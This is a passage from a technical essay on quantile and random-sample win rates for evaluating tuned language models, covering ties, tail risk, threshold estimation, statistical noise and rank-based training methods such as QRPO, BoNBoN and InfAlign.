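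Ties affect the quantile win rate even more. On this maths problem the 85th quantile is a score of 1, which no response can exceed, so the perfect model scores 0%. If matching the threshold counted as a win, the perfect model would score 100% and the reference model 80%. An evaluator can avoid this dependence on how ties are counted by breaking them at random, so that tied responses share the ranks. The reference model's line is then straight again, and the area equals the random-sample win rate with ties counted as half. The best-of-n formula still fails, however. In the two-output example, best-of-4 would beat the 85th quantile 28% of the time, not 48% as the formula gives.

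### Equal areas with different tails

Many different curves enclose the same area. Compare three models, each of which beats a random reference response 75% of the time:

- Best-of-3.
- A *top-half model*, which gives only responses from the better half of the reference model's ranks, all equally often.
- A *hit-or-miss model*, which draws from the top 5% with probability 0.526 and otherwise responds exactly as the reference model would.

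The top-half model's 75% comes from the earlier ten-response example. The hit-or-miss model's average rank is also 0.75 (0.526 × 0.975 + 0.474 × 0.5).

| Model | Random response | 85th quantile | 95th quantile | Bottom tenth | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-3 | 75% | 39% | 14% | 0.1% | 0.43 |
| Top-half | 75% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Hit-or-miss | 75% | 60% | 55% | 4.7% | 0.98 |

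The hit-or-miss model's win rate at the 85th quantile is twice the top-half model's, but it is also the only one of the three models that regularly gives responses from the reference model's bottom tenth. It might well be the better choice for brainstorming slogans, where a person will discard the bad ones. The top-half model seems much safer for medical advice that a patient reads without review. The random-sample win rate is the same for both models, and the 85th-quantile win rate favours the riskier one. A threshold at the 10th percentile would reveal the risk, since the top-half model always exceeds it and the hit-or-miss model fails to 4.7% of the time.

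The top-half model can be produced by a procedure that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses from the reference model until one reaches a set reward. If a share w of reference responses reach that reward, the win rate against a random sample is 1 − w/2 and the KL divergence from the reference model is ln(1/w). Setting w = 0.5 gives the top-half model, which has the same 75% win rate as best-of-3. It needs two draws on average instead of three, but its KL divergence is higher.

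A model that wins 75% of comparisons with random responses can have an 85th-quantile win rate anywhere from 0% to about 88%, a wider range than in this table. The rate is 0% if the model always responds at the 75th percentile. For the upper limit, if a share w of responses have ranks above 0.85, the mean rank is at least 0.85w. A 75% win rate against random responses means the mean rank is 0.75, so w can be at most 0.75/0.85, or about 88%.

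The range narrows if the tuned model is a non-decreasing reweighting of the reference model. Every such model is a mixture of models that draw evenly from some top slice of the ranks, such as the top half or the top 15%. For mixtures with a mean rank of 0.75, the second figure ranges from 30% to 65%. The model that draws evenly from the top half is at the lower limit. A model at the upper limit draws from the top 15% about 59% of the time and otherwise responds as the reference model would. So even when tuning works as intended, the second figure adds information to the first.

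Plots can make these differences look smaller than they are. The curve normally starts at 1 and ends at 0, so two curves must come together at both ends, which is where the best and worst responses are. Ledwina and Zagdański suggest dividing the gap between a curve and the reference line by √(q(1 − q)), which enlarges differences near the ends. In the notation used here, their comparison curve is

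(W(q) − (1 − q)) / √(q(1 − q)).

At the 95th quantile, for instance, the top-half model's lead over the reference model is 5 percentage points, and the rescaled value is 0.23.

### When the two figures rank models differently

Two win rates can also disagree about which of two models is better. Suppose the reference model's rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Three tuned models all have normally distributed rewards with mean 0.5, but with different standard deviations s. The difference between a tuned reward and a reference reward is then normal with mean 0.5 and variance 1 + s². The 85th quantile of the reference rewards is 1.036. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function,

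random-sample win rate = Φ(0.5 / √(1 + s²)),

W(0.85) = 1 − Φ((1.036 − 0.5) / s).

| Model | Random response | 85th quantile | 95th quantile | Bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Narrow (s = 0.5) | 67% | 14% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Same spread (s = 1) | 64% | 30% | 13% | 4% |
| Wide (s = 1.5) | 61% | 36% | 22% | 12% |

The narrow model has the highest win rate against random responses and the lowest at the 85th quantile, where it does slightly worse than the reference model it started from. It has almost eliminated bad responses but also lost many of the very good ones. The wide model reaches the top 5% more than four times as often as the reference model, but it also falls into the bottom tenth a little more often. All three models have the same mean reward, so the mean would not reveal these differences.

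The curves of the narrow and wide models cross at the 69th percentile, where both win 50% of the time. The narrow model has the higher win rate at every threshold below that point, and the wide model has the higher win rate at every threshold above it. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026), which compares forecasts with ROC curves, defines dominance only for curves that do not cross, so neither model dominates here. The choice between them depends on how harmful bad responses are and how valuable excellent ones are.

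No reversal is possible among models that share the reference model's spread, because the ROC curve then depends only on the distance between the two means, and a larger distance raises every quantile win rate and the area together. Irwin and Hautus (2015) describe this equal-variance case as perhaps the most common model of the ROC curve in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*. They also note that the curve may dip below the diagonal when the variances are unequal, as the narrow and wide models' curves do here.

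Ideal tuning produces the equal-variance case when the reference rewards are normal. Multiplying a standard normal density by exp(r/β) moves its mean to 1/β and leaves its standard deviation at 1, so β = 2 gives the model in the third row. If the tuned rewards have a clearly different spread, the reference rewards were not normal, training did not reach the ideal solution, or the developer trained on something other than the scoring reward, such as a transformed version of it.

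The experiments of Wang and colleagues come close to this last situation. Their transformed reward narrowed the spread of training rewards, and their appendix reports the same pattern at several KL divergences. The model trained on the transformed reward also did better than the raw-reward model at the 95th quantile, although the normal example would suggest that it should lose there. Many of the raw-reward model's highest training rewards may have come from errors that the separate scoring reward did not repeat. Or the transformation may have mostly lowered scores that were far above the 95th quantile, which would not turn a win into a loss. We can't tell which explanation is right from the histograms alone, because they show the training reward and the quantile win rates use the scoring reward.

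### What neither figure can detect

Neither win rate measures how large a win is. Gui and colleagues, like Sriraman and Block, count this as an advantage, but it also means that tiny improvements can produce high win rates when the reference model's responses are about equally good. Suppose the reference rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.1, and tuning raises every reward by 0.2. The tuned model then outscores a random reference response 92% of the time and beats the 85th percentile of the reference rewards 83% of the time. If the rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale, people would prefer the tuned response to a random reference response only about 55% of the time.

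The win rates also don't measure how far a response scores above the reference model's best response. *Exact Probability Distribution for the ROC Area under Curve* notes that an ROC curve depends only on the ranks of the observed values, and that its area is 1 whenever all the positive cases outscore all the negative ones. In the earlier ten-response example, the best reference score was 3.4. A tuned model that always scored 3.5 and one that always scored 8.0 would both have win rates of 100% on both measures. The two win rates are therefore of little use for comparing models that have improved well beyond the reference model. Distinguishing between such models would require stronger responses to compare against.

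This problem is more worrying at the bottom of the scale, where a response slightly worse than anything the reference model produces has the same rank, 0, as a catastrophic one. If 1% of a tuned model's responses gave dangerous instructions that the reference model would never give, either win rate would fall by at most one percentage point.

Averaging over prompts can also hide failures. Suppose a tuned model wins 90% of random comparisons on four-fifths of the prompts but only 15% on the rest. Its overall win rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 75%, although tuning made it much worse on one prompt in five. Best-of-n avoids this problem when ties are negligible, because Gui and colleagues' formula gives the same win rate, n/(n + 1), for every prompt. Training doesn't guarantee the same win rate on every prompt. Wang and colleagues report win rates averaged over all the validation prompts, so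 these can't show on how many prompts the model failed to improve.

Even the full win-rate curve, if averaged over prompts, doesn't show whether a model's bad responses are spread across all prompts or concentrated on some. The hit-or-miss model has a 52.6% chance of drawing from the top 5% on every prompt. Another model could always draw from the top 5% on 52.6% of prompts and respond exactly like the reference model on the rest. Averaged over prompts, the two models have identical curves, and so identical win rates against every opponent considered here. But a user who gets a bad response from the first model can ask again and will probably get an excellent one. On prompts where the second model matches the reference model, users gain nothing from the tuning however often they ask. To tell the two models apart, an evaluator needs several tuned responses to each prompt and a separate win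 rate for each prompt.

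## How should the quantile be chosen and estimated?

A threshold can distinguish two tuned models only if many of their responses fall on different sides of it. Suppose the reference model's rewards on every prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Tuning raises the mean by 1.0 in a weaker model and by 1.5 in a stronger one, without changing the standard deviation. The last column below gives the number of prompts an evaluator would need, with one response from each model per prompt, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

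| Threshold | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap (points) | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 98.87% | 99.73% | 0.86 | about 1,200 |
| 50th | 84% | 93% | 9 | about 140 |
| 85th | 49% | 68% | 19 | about 80 |
| 95th | 26% | 44% | 18 | about 80 |
| 99th | 9% | 20% | 11 | about 120 |
| 99.9th | 1.8% | 5.6% | 3.8 | about 310 |

Nearly every response wins against the 10th percentile and loses against the 99.9th. The gap between the two models' win rates is widest at the 89th percentile, halfway between their means. The gap changes little near that point, so the 85th and 95th percentiles, which Wang and colleagues used for scoring, work about equally well in this example.

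The most informative threshold rises as tuning gets stronger. If rewards are normally distributed, ideal tuning that raises the mean by μ standard deviations produces a KL divergence of μ²/2 nats. The win rate at the 85th percentile is then 49% at 0.5 nats, 83% at 2 nats and 99.8% at 8 nats. Real win rates should rise more slowly, because the scoring reward only partly agrees with the training reward. But if a plot against KL uses only one threshold, the methods may still be hard to distinguish at high KL. Adding a higher threshold there takes little work if the evaluator has kept the scores.

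A low threshold may still be worth the prompts it requires where bad responses do harm. In the first row of the table, the weaker model fails 1.13% of the time and the stronger one 0.27%, a difference that could well justify 1,200 prompts. In any case, it is safer to fix the thresholds in advance or choose them on separate pilot prompts, because choosing the threshold with the widest gap after seeing the results favors gaps that noise has widened.

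### Evidence from opponents of different strength

The best evidence on this kind of saturation comes from leaderboards, which often compare every model with one common opponent, called the anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai et al., 2026) tested 22 models as anchors on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests and creative writing tasks. Five language-model judges each compared every pair of models on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 verdicts. For each judge, the paper measured how closely the ranking from a single anchor matched the ranking from all pairs.

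Middling models were the best anchors, and the strongest and weakest were the worst. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on Gemma 3 27B had 5 of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order, while the ranking based on OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, had 21. o3 was the worst anchor under all five judges, and also when the rankings were compared with a human ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous responses.

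The reason is the same as in the table above. o3 beat every rival on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts don't show which rival is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor. Averaged over pairs of models, about 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the best anchor on this measure.

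That loss means evaluations need more prompts. Suppose one model gets the better verdict on 55% of the prompts that separate it from another. Detecting this with 80% power takes 617 informative prompts, or 1,012 prompts in total if 61% are informative and 1,372 if 45% are. Arena-Hard has 750. With an average anchor, a test that also uses the size of each win reduces the total from 1,143 to about 930, which is still more than Arena-Hard has.

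Using more prompts did not make up for a bad anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues drew random sets of 50 to 750 prompts and compared the resulting rankings with the human ranking. With about 600 prompts, the average anchor did nearly as well as the full set of pairwise comparisons, but o3 as an anchor was still far behind.

This evidence applies only partly to the choice of a quantile. A leaderboard uses its anchor to rank many unrelated models, but a developer who tunes a model wants to know how much it improved on its starting point, so the reference model is the natural opponent even if it is much weaker. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise using a natural baseline where one exists. An anchor model is also strong on some prompts and weak on others, whereas the 85th percentile is equally hard for the reference model to beat on every prompt. The inverted U is therefore no reason to think that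 the median is the best quantile. "Mediocre" in the study means close in ability to the models being compared, and for two well-tuned models the closest threshold may be the 95th percentile.

The same mechanism applies here. In the normal example, if the two models' results on a prompt are independent, they get different results on 51% of prompts at the 85th percentile, 20% at the median and 1.4% at the 10th percentile. A small pilot should reveal differences this large between quantiles. Using only 10 prompts and at least three models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated how informative each anchor was, and their estimates had a correlation above 0.86 with the full results.

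### Finding the threshold for one prompt

Nobody knows the exact 85th quantile of a language model's rewards, so an evaluator has to estimate it from samples, separately for each prompt. From their 64 SFT responses per prompt, Wang and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They then trained two models to predict these two numbers from the prompt alone. Assuming that the rewards for a prompt follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, they set

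threshold = predicted mean + s × predicted standard deviation,

where s depends on the quantile. It is about 0.7 for the 75th, 1.04 for the 85th and 1.64 for the 95th. The predictors can supply any quantile for a new prompt without further sampling, and they smooth out some of the noise in the 64 samples.

The paper gives this procedure for the thresholds in the training reward, but it does not say whether the T5-XXL thresholds used for scoring were estimated with the same kind of predictors or directly from sampled responses. This matters because the two methods make different errors.

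The direct method sorts the 64 rewards and takes the 55th smallest as the threshold. Without ties, a fresh reference response is equally likely to have any of the 65 ranks in the combined set, and it beats the threshold if it is among the top 10. The reference model therefore wins 10/65, or 15.4%, of the time, whatever the shape of its reward distribution. In general, it beats the k-th smallest of n rewards with probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). Some sample sizes give the target win rate exactly. For example, with 59 responses, the 51st smallest gives 15% and the 57th smallest gives 5%.

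That 15.4% is an average over possible samples. On any one prompt, the threshold's true quantile rank follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, which here has mean 0.846 and standard deviation

√(55 × 10 / (65² × 66)) ≈ 0.044.

For about 90% of prompts, the estimated 85th percentile lies between the true 77th and 91st percentiles. This uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many, or about 256 responses per prompt.

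Much of this noise averages out over prompts, but it also causes a small bias. For example, best-of-4 has a true win rate of 47.8% at the 85th quantile. Its win-rate curve bends downwards, so a threshold that is too high removes more wins than one that is too low by the same amount adds. When the threshold is the 17th smallest of 19 responses, which the reference model beats exactly 15% of the time, best-of-4 wins 45.3% on average. With the 55th smallest of 64, it wins 47.9%, because that threshold is slightly easier to beat, which happens to offset the bias.

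Training methods often use fewer samples. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to imitate best-of-n. It estimates quantile ranks from 16 reference responses per prompt during training and 32 in evaluation, and reports that this was very effective. With 16 samples, the estimate for a response at the 85th percentile has a standard deviation of about 0.09. Such errors probably matter less in training, where they average out over many updates, than in a claim about one prompt. However, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* reports that estimating the ranks from more reference rewards per prompt improved its trained models.

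### When rewards are not normal

The fitted predictors avoid some sampling noise, but they depend on the shape of the reward distribution. Suppose the rewards for a prompt are exponentially distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so that most responses score low and a few score very high. Even with the exact mean and standard deviation, the normal formula puts the 85th percentile at 1 + 1.036 = 2.036. The reward of a response from the reference model exceeds that value with probability e^(−2.036), or about 13.0%, instead of 15%. The table also includes the mirror image of this distribution, where most responses score near a maximum and a few score much lower.

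| Nominal quantile | Intended reference win rate | Long upper tail | Long lower tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 50% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 75th | 25% | 18.7% | 27.8% |
| 85th | 15% | 13.0% | 0% |
| 95th | 5% | 7.1% | 0% |

When the reference model's scores have a long upper tail, the estimated 85th quantile is slightly too high and the estimated 95th is too low. The error is largest at the estimated median, which the reference model beats only 37% of the time instead of 50%. When the scores have a long lower tail, the estimated 85th quantile is above the best score any reference response can get, so even a tuned model that always matched the reference model's best response would lose every time.

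These distributions are extreme, but skewed rewards are not rare. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* found a right tail in its own reference rewards and warns that assuming a specific distribution could introduce significant errors. If the skew is similar across prompts, an evaluator can keep the predictors and adjust s until fresh reference responses win 15% of the time. For the exponential rewards, this would lower s from 1.04 to 0.90. If some prompts have a long upper tail and others a long lower one, the adjustment would correct the average win rate but leave errors on individual prompts. Sessa and colleagues also tried a model that learns to predict quantiles directly, which doesn't require assuming that rewards are normally distributed.

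For evaluation, as opposed to training, the direct method seems the better default. Estimating thresholds for 500 prompts takes 32,000 reference responses, but the same thresholds work for every tuned model in the study.

### Tied scores

Ties are a bigger problem when the reward only marks answers right or wrong. They were common in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), where the reference model answered 16,254 training prompts 24 times each, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. All 24 answers were correct on 19.0% of the prompts, and at most one was correct on 36.7%.

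The 85th quantile of such data is the 21st smallest of the 24 rewards. If the reference model gets at least four answers right, this quantile is 1, which no response can exceed. If at most one of the 24 answers is correct, any correct response wins. The quantile win rate would therefore measure accuracy on the hardest prompts and give every model zero on the others.

An evaluator can get the average effect of random tie-breaking without drawing any random numbers. Sessa and colleagues distinguish the share of reference responses that score strictly below a given response, F⁻, from the share that score no higher, F. A tied response occupies the ranks from F⁻ to F. It should get full credit if that whole range is above the quantile q, none if the range is below, and otherwise the fraction above it:

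credit = (F − q) / (F − F⁻).

In the earlier maths example, where the reference model is correct 80% of the time, correct answers occupy the ranks from 0.2 to 1. At the 85th quantile, each correct answer scores 0.15/0.8 = 0.1875. The reference model then scores 0.8 × 0.1875 = 15%, as it should, and a perfect model scores 18.75%. The difference is small because the reward provides little information about improvement on this prompt.

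Sampling can also make ties look more complete than they are. If a reference model answers a prompt correctly 95% of the time, all 24 sampled answers will be correct in 29% of samples, and its errors will not show up. Stating how many prompts have identical scores for all reference responses is useful because a low win rate may be due mostly to those prompts.

### Noise from prompts and opponents

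Even with perfect thresholds, the estimated win rate is uncertain because an evaluation uses a limited set of prompts. If the true quantile win rate is 30%, then 500 prompts with one tuned response each give a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, or a 95% interval of about plus or minus 4 points.

Sampling more responses to the same prompts reduces the standard error less than the number of responses would imply, because some prompts are harder to improve on than others. Suppose the win rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 25 points. Ten responses to each of the 500 prompts reduce the standard error to 1.2 points. Treating the 5,000 results as independent would give 0.6 points and make the interval about half as wide as it should be.

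Resampling whole prompts (the bootstrap) avoids this mistake. The evaluator draws 500 prompts at random with replacement, takes all the results for each prompt drawn, recomputes the win rate, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the recomputed values is an approximate confidence interval. To compare two tuned models, the evaluator should use the same drawn prompts for both, so that a run of easy prompts helps both. The interval includes the random error in thresholds estimated separately for each prompt, but not the error in fitted predictors, which affects many prompts in the same direction and stays the same in every redraw.

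The random-sample win rate has a further source of noise because its opponent is a random draw. For example, best-of-3 wins 75% of the time, and with 500 prompts and one opponent each, the standard error is 1.9 points. If all prompts have the same win-rate curve, using four opponents per prompt reduces the standard error to 1.2 points. Using 64 reduces it to 0.9, which would take about 2,350 prompts with one opponent each. With a scoring reward, the 64 responses already sampled for the threshold can serve as opponents with no extra sampling or scoring. A judge has to read every new pair, so four opponents may be a sensible compromise.

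Another way to reduce noise is to use the same random numbers when sampling from both models. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a probability distribution. If two similar models share the random numbers behind these draws, they tend to give similar responses. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), comparing the accuracy of two Llama models on multiple-choice questions in college computer science took 40% fewer samples with shared random numbers, and up to 75% fewer for more similar models.

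However, sharing random numbers can change the win rate itself. For example, a tuned model might always score 0.1 higher than the reference model when both use the same random numbers. If reference scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the tuned model beats an independently drawn reference response 52.8% of the time, but wins 100% of the time when the random numbers are shared. Both figures are correct, but only the independent one equals the area under the win-rate curve.

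Corvelo Benz and colleagues saw a milder version of this when GPT-4o judged six Llama models on 500 chat questions. The 8-billion-parameter model and its compressed 8-bit copy were statistically tied under independent generation, with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared random numbers, the win rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original ranked first alone. Sharing random numbers also increased ties between the two models by 24%. They suggest that the ranking with shared random numbers may be more intuitive, since neither model can be luckier than the other.

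The quantile win rate does not have this problem. Each response passes or fails against a fixed threshold, so the expected difference between two tuned models' quantile win rates is the same with shared or independent random numbers. Sharing them can change only the noise in the estimate. It should help most when the models have moved little from a common reference model. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found almost no benefit when the models were very different.

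### Estimating win rates from logged responses

Sometimes the trustworthy score is a user's reaction, which exists only for responses the reference model has already given. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate from such logs how well best-of-n would have done, with only one logged response and reaction per prompt.

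Without ties, a response with quantile rank F is n·F^(n−1) times as likely under best-of-n as under the reference model. For n = 4, a response at the median becomes half as likely and one at the 90th percentile 2.9 times as likely. Weighting each logged reaction by this factor and averaging gives the expected reaction to best-of-n. The reaction can be any outcome, so the average is the random-sample win rate when the reaction is the result of a comparison with a random reference response, and the quantile win rate when it is a pass or fail against a threshold.

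The ranks have to come from extra reference responses, and simply inserting an estimated rank into the formula gives a biased weight. For a response at the median and n = 4, ranks estimated from 16 extra samples give an average weight of 0.59 where the true value is 0.50, because cubing the estimate magnifies errors upwards more than downwards. Schweisthal and colleagues count the extra responses that score lower. If L of the M extra responses do, the weight is

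n · C(L, n − 1) / C(M, n − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that n − 1 competitors drawn from the extra responses would all lose. It is right on average for any M of at least n − 1. Their full method has a version for repeated responses and adds a model that predicts the reactions, which usually reduces the noise and causes no bias if the predictions are wrong.

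In a simulation with 4,096 logged responses, rewards of 0 or 1 and deliberately bad predictions, using the predictions alone gave an average error of 0.049 at n = 8, compared with 0.001 for the full method. But the full method's 95% confidence interval widened from 0.05 at n = 8 to 0.46 at n = 256, which is too wide to be very useful. At n = 256, about 95% of the weight falls on the top 1.2% of logged responses, so the result depends mostly on a few dozen rewards.

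The method works only for best-of-n, where the selection rule determines the weights. For a model tuned by reinforcement learning, the evaluator would need either new responses from that model or the probabilities that it and the reference model assign to each logged response.

### Measuring the reference model's own win rate

Evaluators can catch most of the threshold errors described here with little extra work by drawing fresh responses from the reference model, scoring them against the same thresholds as the tuned model's, and reporting how often they win. If they win 13% of the time where the label implies 15%, or 7% where it implies 5%, readers can see the error and judge the tuned model against the right baseline. For example, a tuned model that wins 10% of the time at a nominal 95th quantile appears to have doubled the reference model's 5% win rate. If the reference model actually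 wins 7.1% of the time, the improvement is about 40%.

Checking the threshold requires responses that were not used to set it. If the threshold is the 55th smallest of 64 scores and there are no ties, exactly nine of those 64 responses score higher, so testing them again would always give 14.1%, however accurate the threshold is. With 500 prompts, one new response per prompt gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Ten per prompt would reduce it to about 0.5 if new responses were equally likely to exceed the threshold on every prompt. An average of 15% could still combine prompts at 0% with prompts at 30%, so it is worth reporting the rate for each type of prompt as well.

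## What happens when a model is trained on the quantity that scores it?

The random-sample win rate is the average quantile rank of the tuned model's responses, so a developer who wants to raise it can use quantile rank as the training reward. If U is the rank of a response from the tuned model π, the usual objective becomes

E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = W(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The model that maximises this has the highest win rate possible at its KL divergence, because any model with a higher win rate at the same divergence would give the right-hand side a higher value. This is guaranteed only for win rates measured with the reward that defines the ranks. Balashankar and colleagues point out that IPO, an earlier method for tuning on preferences, has the same objective.

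### Rank and log rank

The reference model's ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the exact solution reweights a response at rank u in proportion to exp(u/β). Gui and colleagues derive its win rate and KL divergence, which with c = 1/β are

W = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c and KL = cW − ln((e^c − 1)/c).

For β = 0.1, the tuned model beats a random reference response 90% of the time, at 1.30 nats.

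Training on the logarithm of the rank leads to best-of-n instead. It gives a response at rank u a weight proportional to exp(log(u)/β) = u^(1/β), while best-of-n gives it a weight of n · u^(n−1). These weights are proportional when 1/β = n − 1, so training on log rank with β = 0.1 corresponds to best-of-11.

The logarithm of rank emphasizes bad responses more than plain rank does. Moving a response from rank 0.01 to 0.02 raises the logarithm as much as moving one from 0.5 to 1, whereas the second move raises plain rank fifty times as much as the first. Best-of-2, for example, has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats and wins 66.7% of comparisons with random responses. A model trained on plain rank to the same divergence wins 67.6%. It also beats the 85th percentile more often than best-of-2 (32% against 28%), but 2.9% of its responses fall in the reference model's bottom tenth, compared with 1% for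 best-of-2.

Gui and colleagues show that this gap in the random-sample win rate, just under one percentage point, is the largest for any n, and conclude that best-of-n is essentially optimal. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that Best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws a random number of samples, is practically equivalent to the exact optimum.

### Imitating best-of-n in one draw

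Best-of-n needs n draws for every answer. Gui and colleagues' BoNBoN trains a model to imitate the best-of-n distribution with one draw per answer. For each training prompt, they draw n responses from the reference model and keep the best and the worst. One part of the training loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the best response. This part has the right target but needs a lot of data, and training on it alone barely improved on the reference model.

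The other part compares the best response with the worst. Under best-of-n, the log-probability gap between them should exceed the reference model's gap by an average of

(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is about 18.2 nats for n = 8. This fixes the target, so there is no penalty strength to search for. But the comparison alone has a loophole. The model can make both responses less likely, as long as the worst falls further, and in practice the freed probability tended to go to very long responses. The fine-tuning term closes the loophole by keeping the best response likely.

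Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, using Anthropic's dialogues and Reddit posts to summarise. Rival methods that reached similar win rates nearly doubled the average response length, a change that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect. The same reward model was used to produce both the training preferences and the win rates. The win rates are therefore good evidence that BoNBoN raises a given score efficiently, but not that people would prefer its responses.

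### Training on single responses

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO) uses the even spread of ranks to solve a different problem. Written out in full, the ideal tuned model for a reward R satisfies

β · log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) = R(x, y) − β · log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If Z were known, a developer could train on one response at a time by fitting the left side to the right. For a raw reward, Z is the average of exp(R/β) over reference responses, and rare high scores dominate that average. The paper calculates that estimating it for normally distributed rewards with β = 0.1 would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoid the problem by comparing two responses to the same prompt, which cancels Z.

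With quantile rank as the reward, Z is the same for every prompt and has an exact formula:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β · (exp(1/β) − 1).

For β = 0.1, the normalizing constant is about 2,203. The top-ranked response should then become 10 times as likely, and the median response about a fifteenth as likely. A response at rank 0.77 should stay equally likely. This break-even rank rises to 0.95 for β = 0.01, so training with a weaker penalty lowers the probability of nearly everything the reference model writes.

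QRPO needed few reference responses in the experiments. On the Magpie-Air dataset it used one per prompt, so the estimated rank was either 0 or 1, depending on whether the training response beat a single random reference response. This estimate was very noisy but right on average. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, up from 18.1%, while the best rival method, SimPO, reached 49.2%. On UltraFeedback, with three reference responses per prompt, the figures were 49.8% and 47.0%. For Mistral 7B, QRPO and the best rivals were nearly tied. AlpacaEval 2 compares responses with those of an outside model, so at least for Llama the improvement was not limited to comparisons with the reference model used in training.

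One reference response was enough on Magpie-Air because its training responses came from a stronger model and outscored nearly everything the reference model produced. Using more reference responses helped mainly when the training responses came from the reference model itself. In preliminary experiments, log rank gave slightly worse results than plain rank, although the two have similar ideal solutions.

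The formula for Z doesn't work when many responses tie. In the earlier maths example, the reference model is correct 80% of the time. QRPO defines rank as the share of reference responses that score no higher, so every correct answer has rank 1. The formula would then make each correct answer 10 times as likely, giving them a total probability of 8, which is impossible. The paper derives a separate calculation of Z for rewards with only a few possible values.

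*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) generalises the constant to a family of targets with a parameter k. At k = 1, the target matches QRPO's. For larger k, the equations are the same as those for maximising the chance that the best of k tuned responses beats one random reference response.

Like the two win rates, a training reward based on rank stops being informative once the tuned model regularly outscores everything the reference model produces. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* acknowledges this and suggests training in rounds, with the latest model as the new reference each time. Win rates in later rounds would then have a different baseline, so a developer who wants to measure the total improvement has to keep comparing against the original reference model.

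### When someone selects among the responses

An application may draw several responses from a model and show the user the best one, and an attacker may ask for a dangerous answer many times and keep the most harmful reply. Balashankar and colleagues define a win rate for each case. The best-of-N win rate compares the highest-scoring of N responses from each model, and the worst-of-N win rate compares the lowest-scoring.

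These win rates can differ greatly between models with the same ordinary win rate. The table shows them for the three models from the earlier comparison of tails. Each beats a random reference response 75% of the time. The top-half model draws evenly from the better half of the reference model's ranks. The hit-or-miss model draws from the top 5% about half the time and otherwise responds as the reference model would.

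| Model | One response each | Best of four each | Worst of four each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-3 | 75% | 75% | 91% |
| Top-half | 75% | 69% | 97% |
| Hit-or-miss | 75% | 91% | 70% |

The hit-or-miss model is the best choice if an application selects the best of four responses and the worst choice if an attacker selects the worst of four.

Training for selection is harder than training for the ordinary win rate, because the value of a response depends on what else the tuned model would draw. A very good response adds little if three equally good ones usually accompany it. For best-of-N, Balashankar and colleagues show that the right reward for a response at rank u is

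Φ(u) = −N² ∫ᵤ¹ F(v)^(N−1) · v^(N−1) dv,

where F(v) is the share of the tuned model's responses with rank v or lower. With N = 1 this is u − 1, which is plain rank minus a constant. For larger N the reward depends on F, and F depends on the reward, so they solve for both by repeated substitution. Because the calculation uses ranks alone, they need to do it only once for each N and β.

Simple exponential rewards were nearly as good. The reward for best-of-4 is e^(10u), which gives the top-ranked response 2.7 times the reward of one at rank 0.9 and 148 times the reward of the median. The reward for worst-of-4 is −e^(−10u), so moving a response from rank 0 to 0.1 raises its reward by 0.63, while moving one from 0.5 to 1 raises it by less than 0.01. Plain rank and log rank, which are optimal or nearly so for the ordinary win rate, did worse than the exponential rewards in both calculations. Balashankar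 and colleagues conclude that the ordinary win rate is not a sufficient measure when someone selects among responses.

InfAlign-CTRL was tested on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on Reddit summaries. PaLM-2 S served as both the language model and the training reward model. Ranks were estimated from 100 reference responses per prompt. By a standard bound, every estimated rank should be within about 0.14 of the true rank for 95% of prompts. The larger PaLM-2 M, which scored the results, agreed with human labels about 77% of the time, roughly as often as human raters agree with each other.

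InfAlign-CTRL improved on the best existing method by up to 3% in best-of-4 win rate on helpfulness, up to 8% in best-of-4 win rate on summaries, and up to 5% in worst-of-4 win rate on harmlessness. Some advantage was expected because only InfAlign-CTRL trained for the win rate used in the test. The more informative result is that models trained with e^(5u) and e^(10u) beat the existing methods on helpfulness at N = 2, 4 and 32, so the choice of N in training does not need to be exact.

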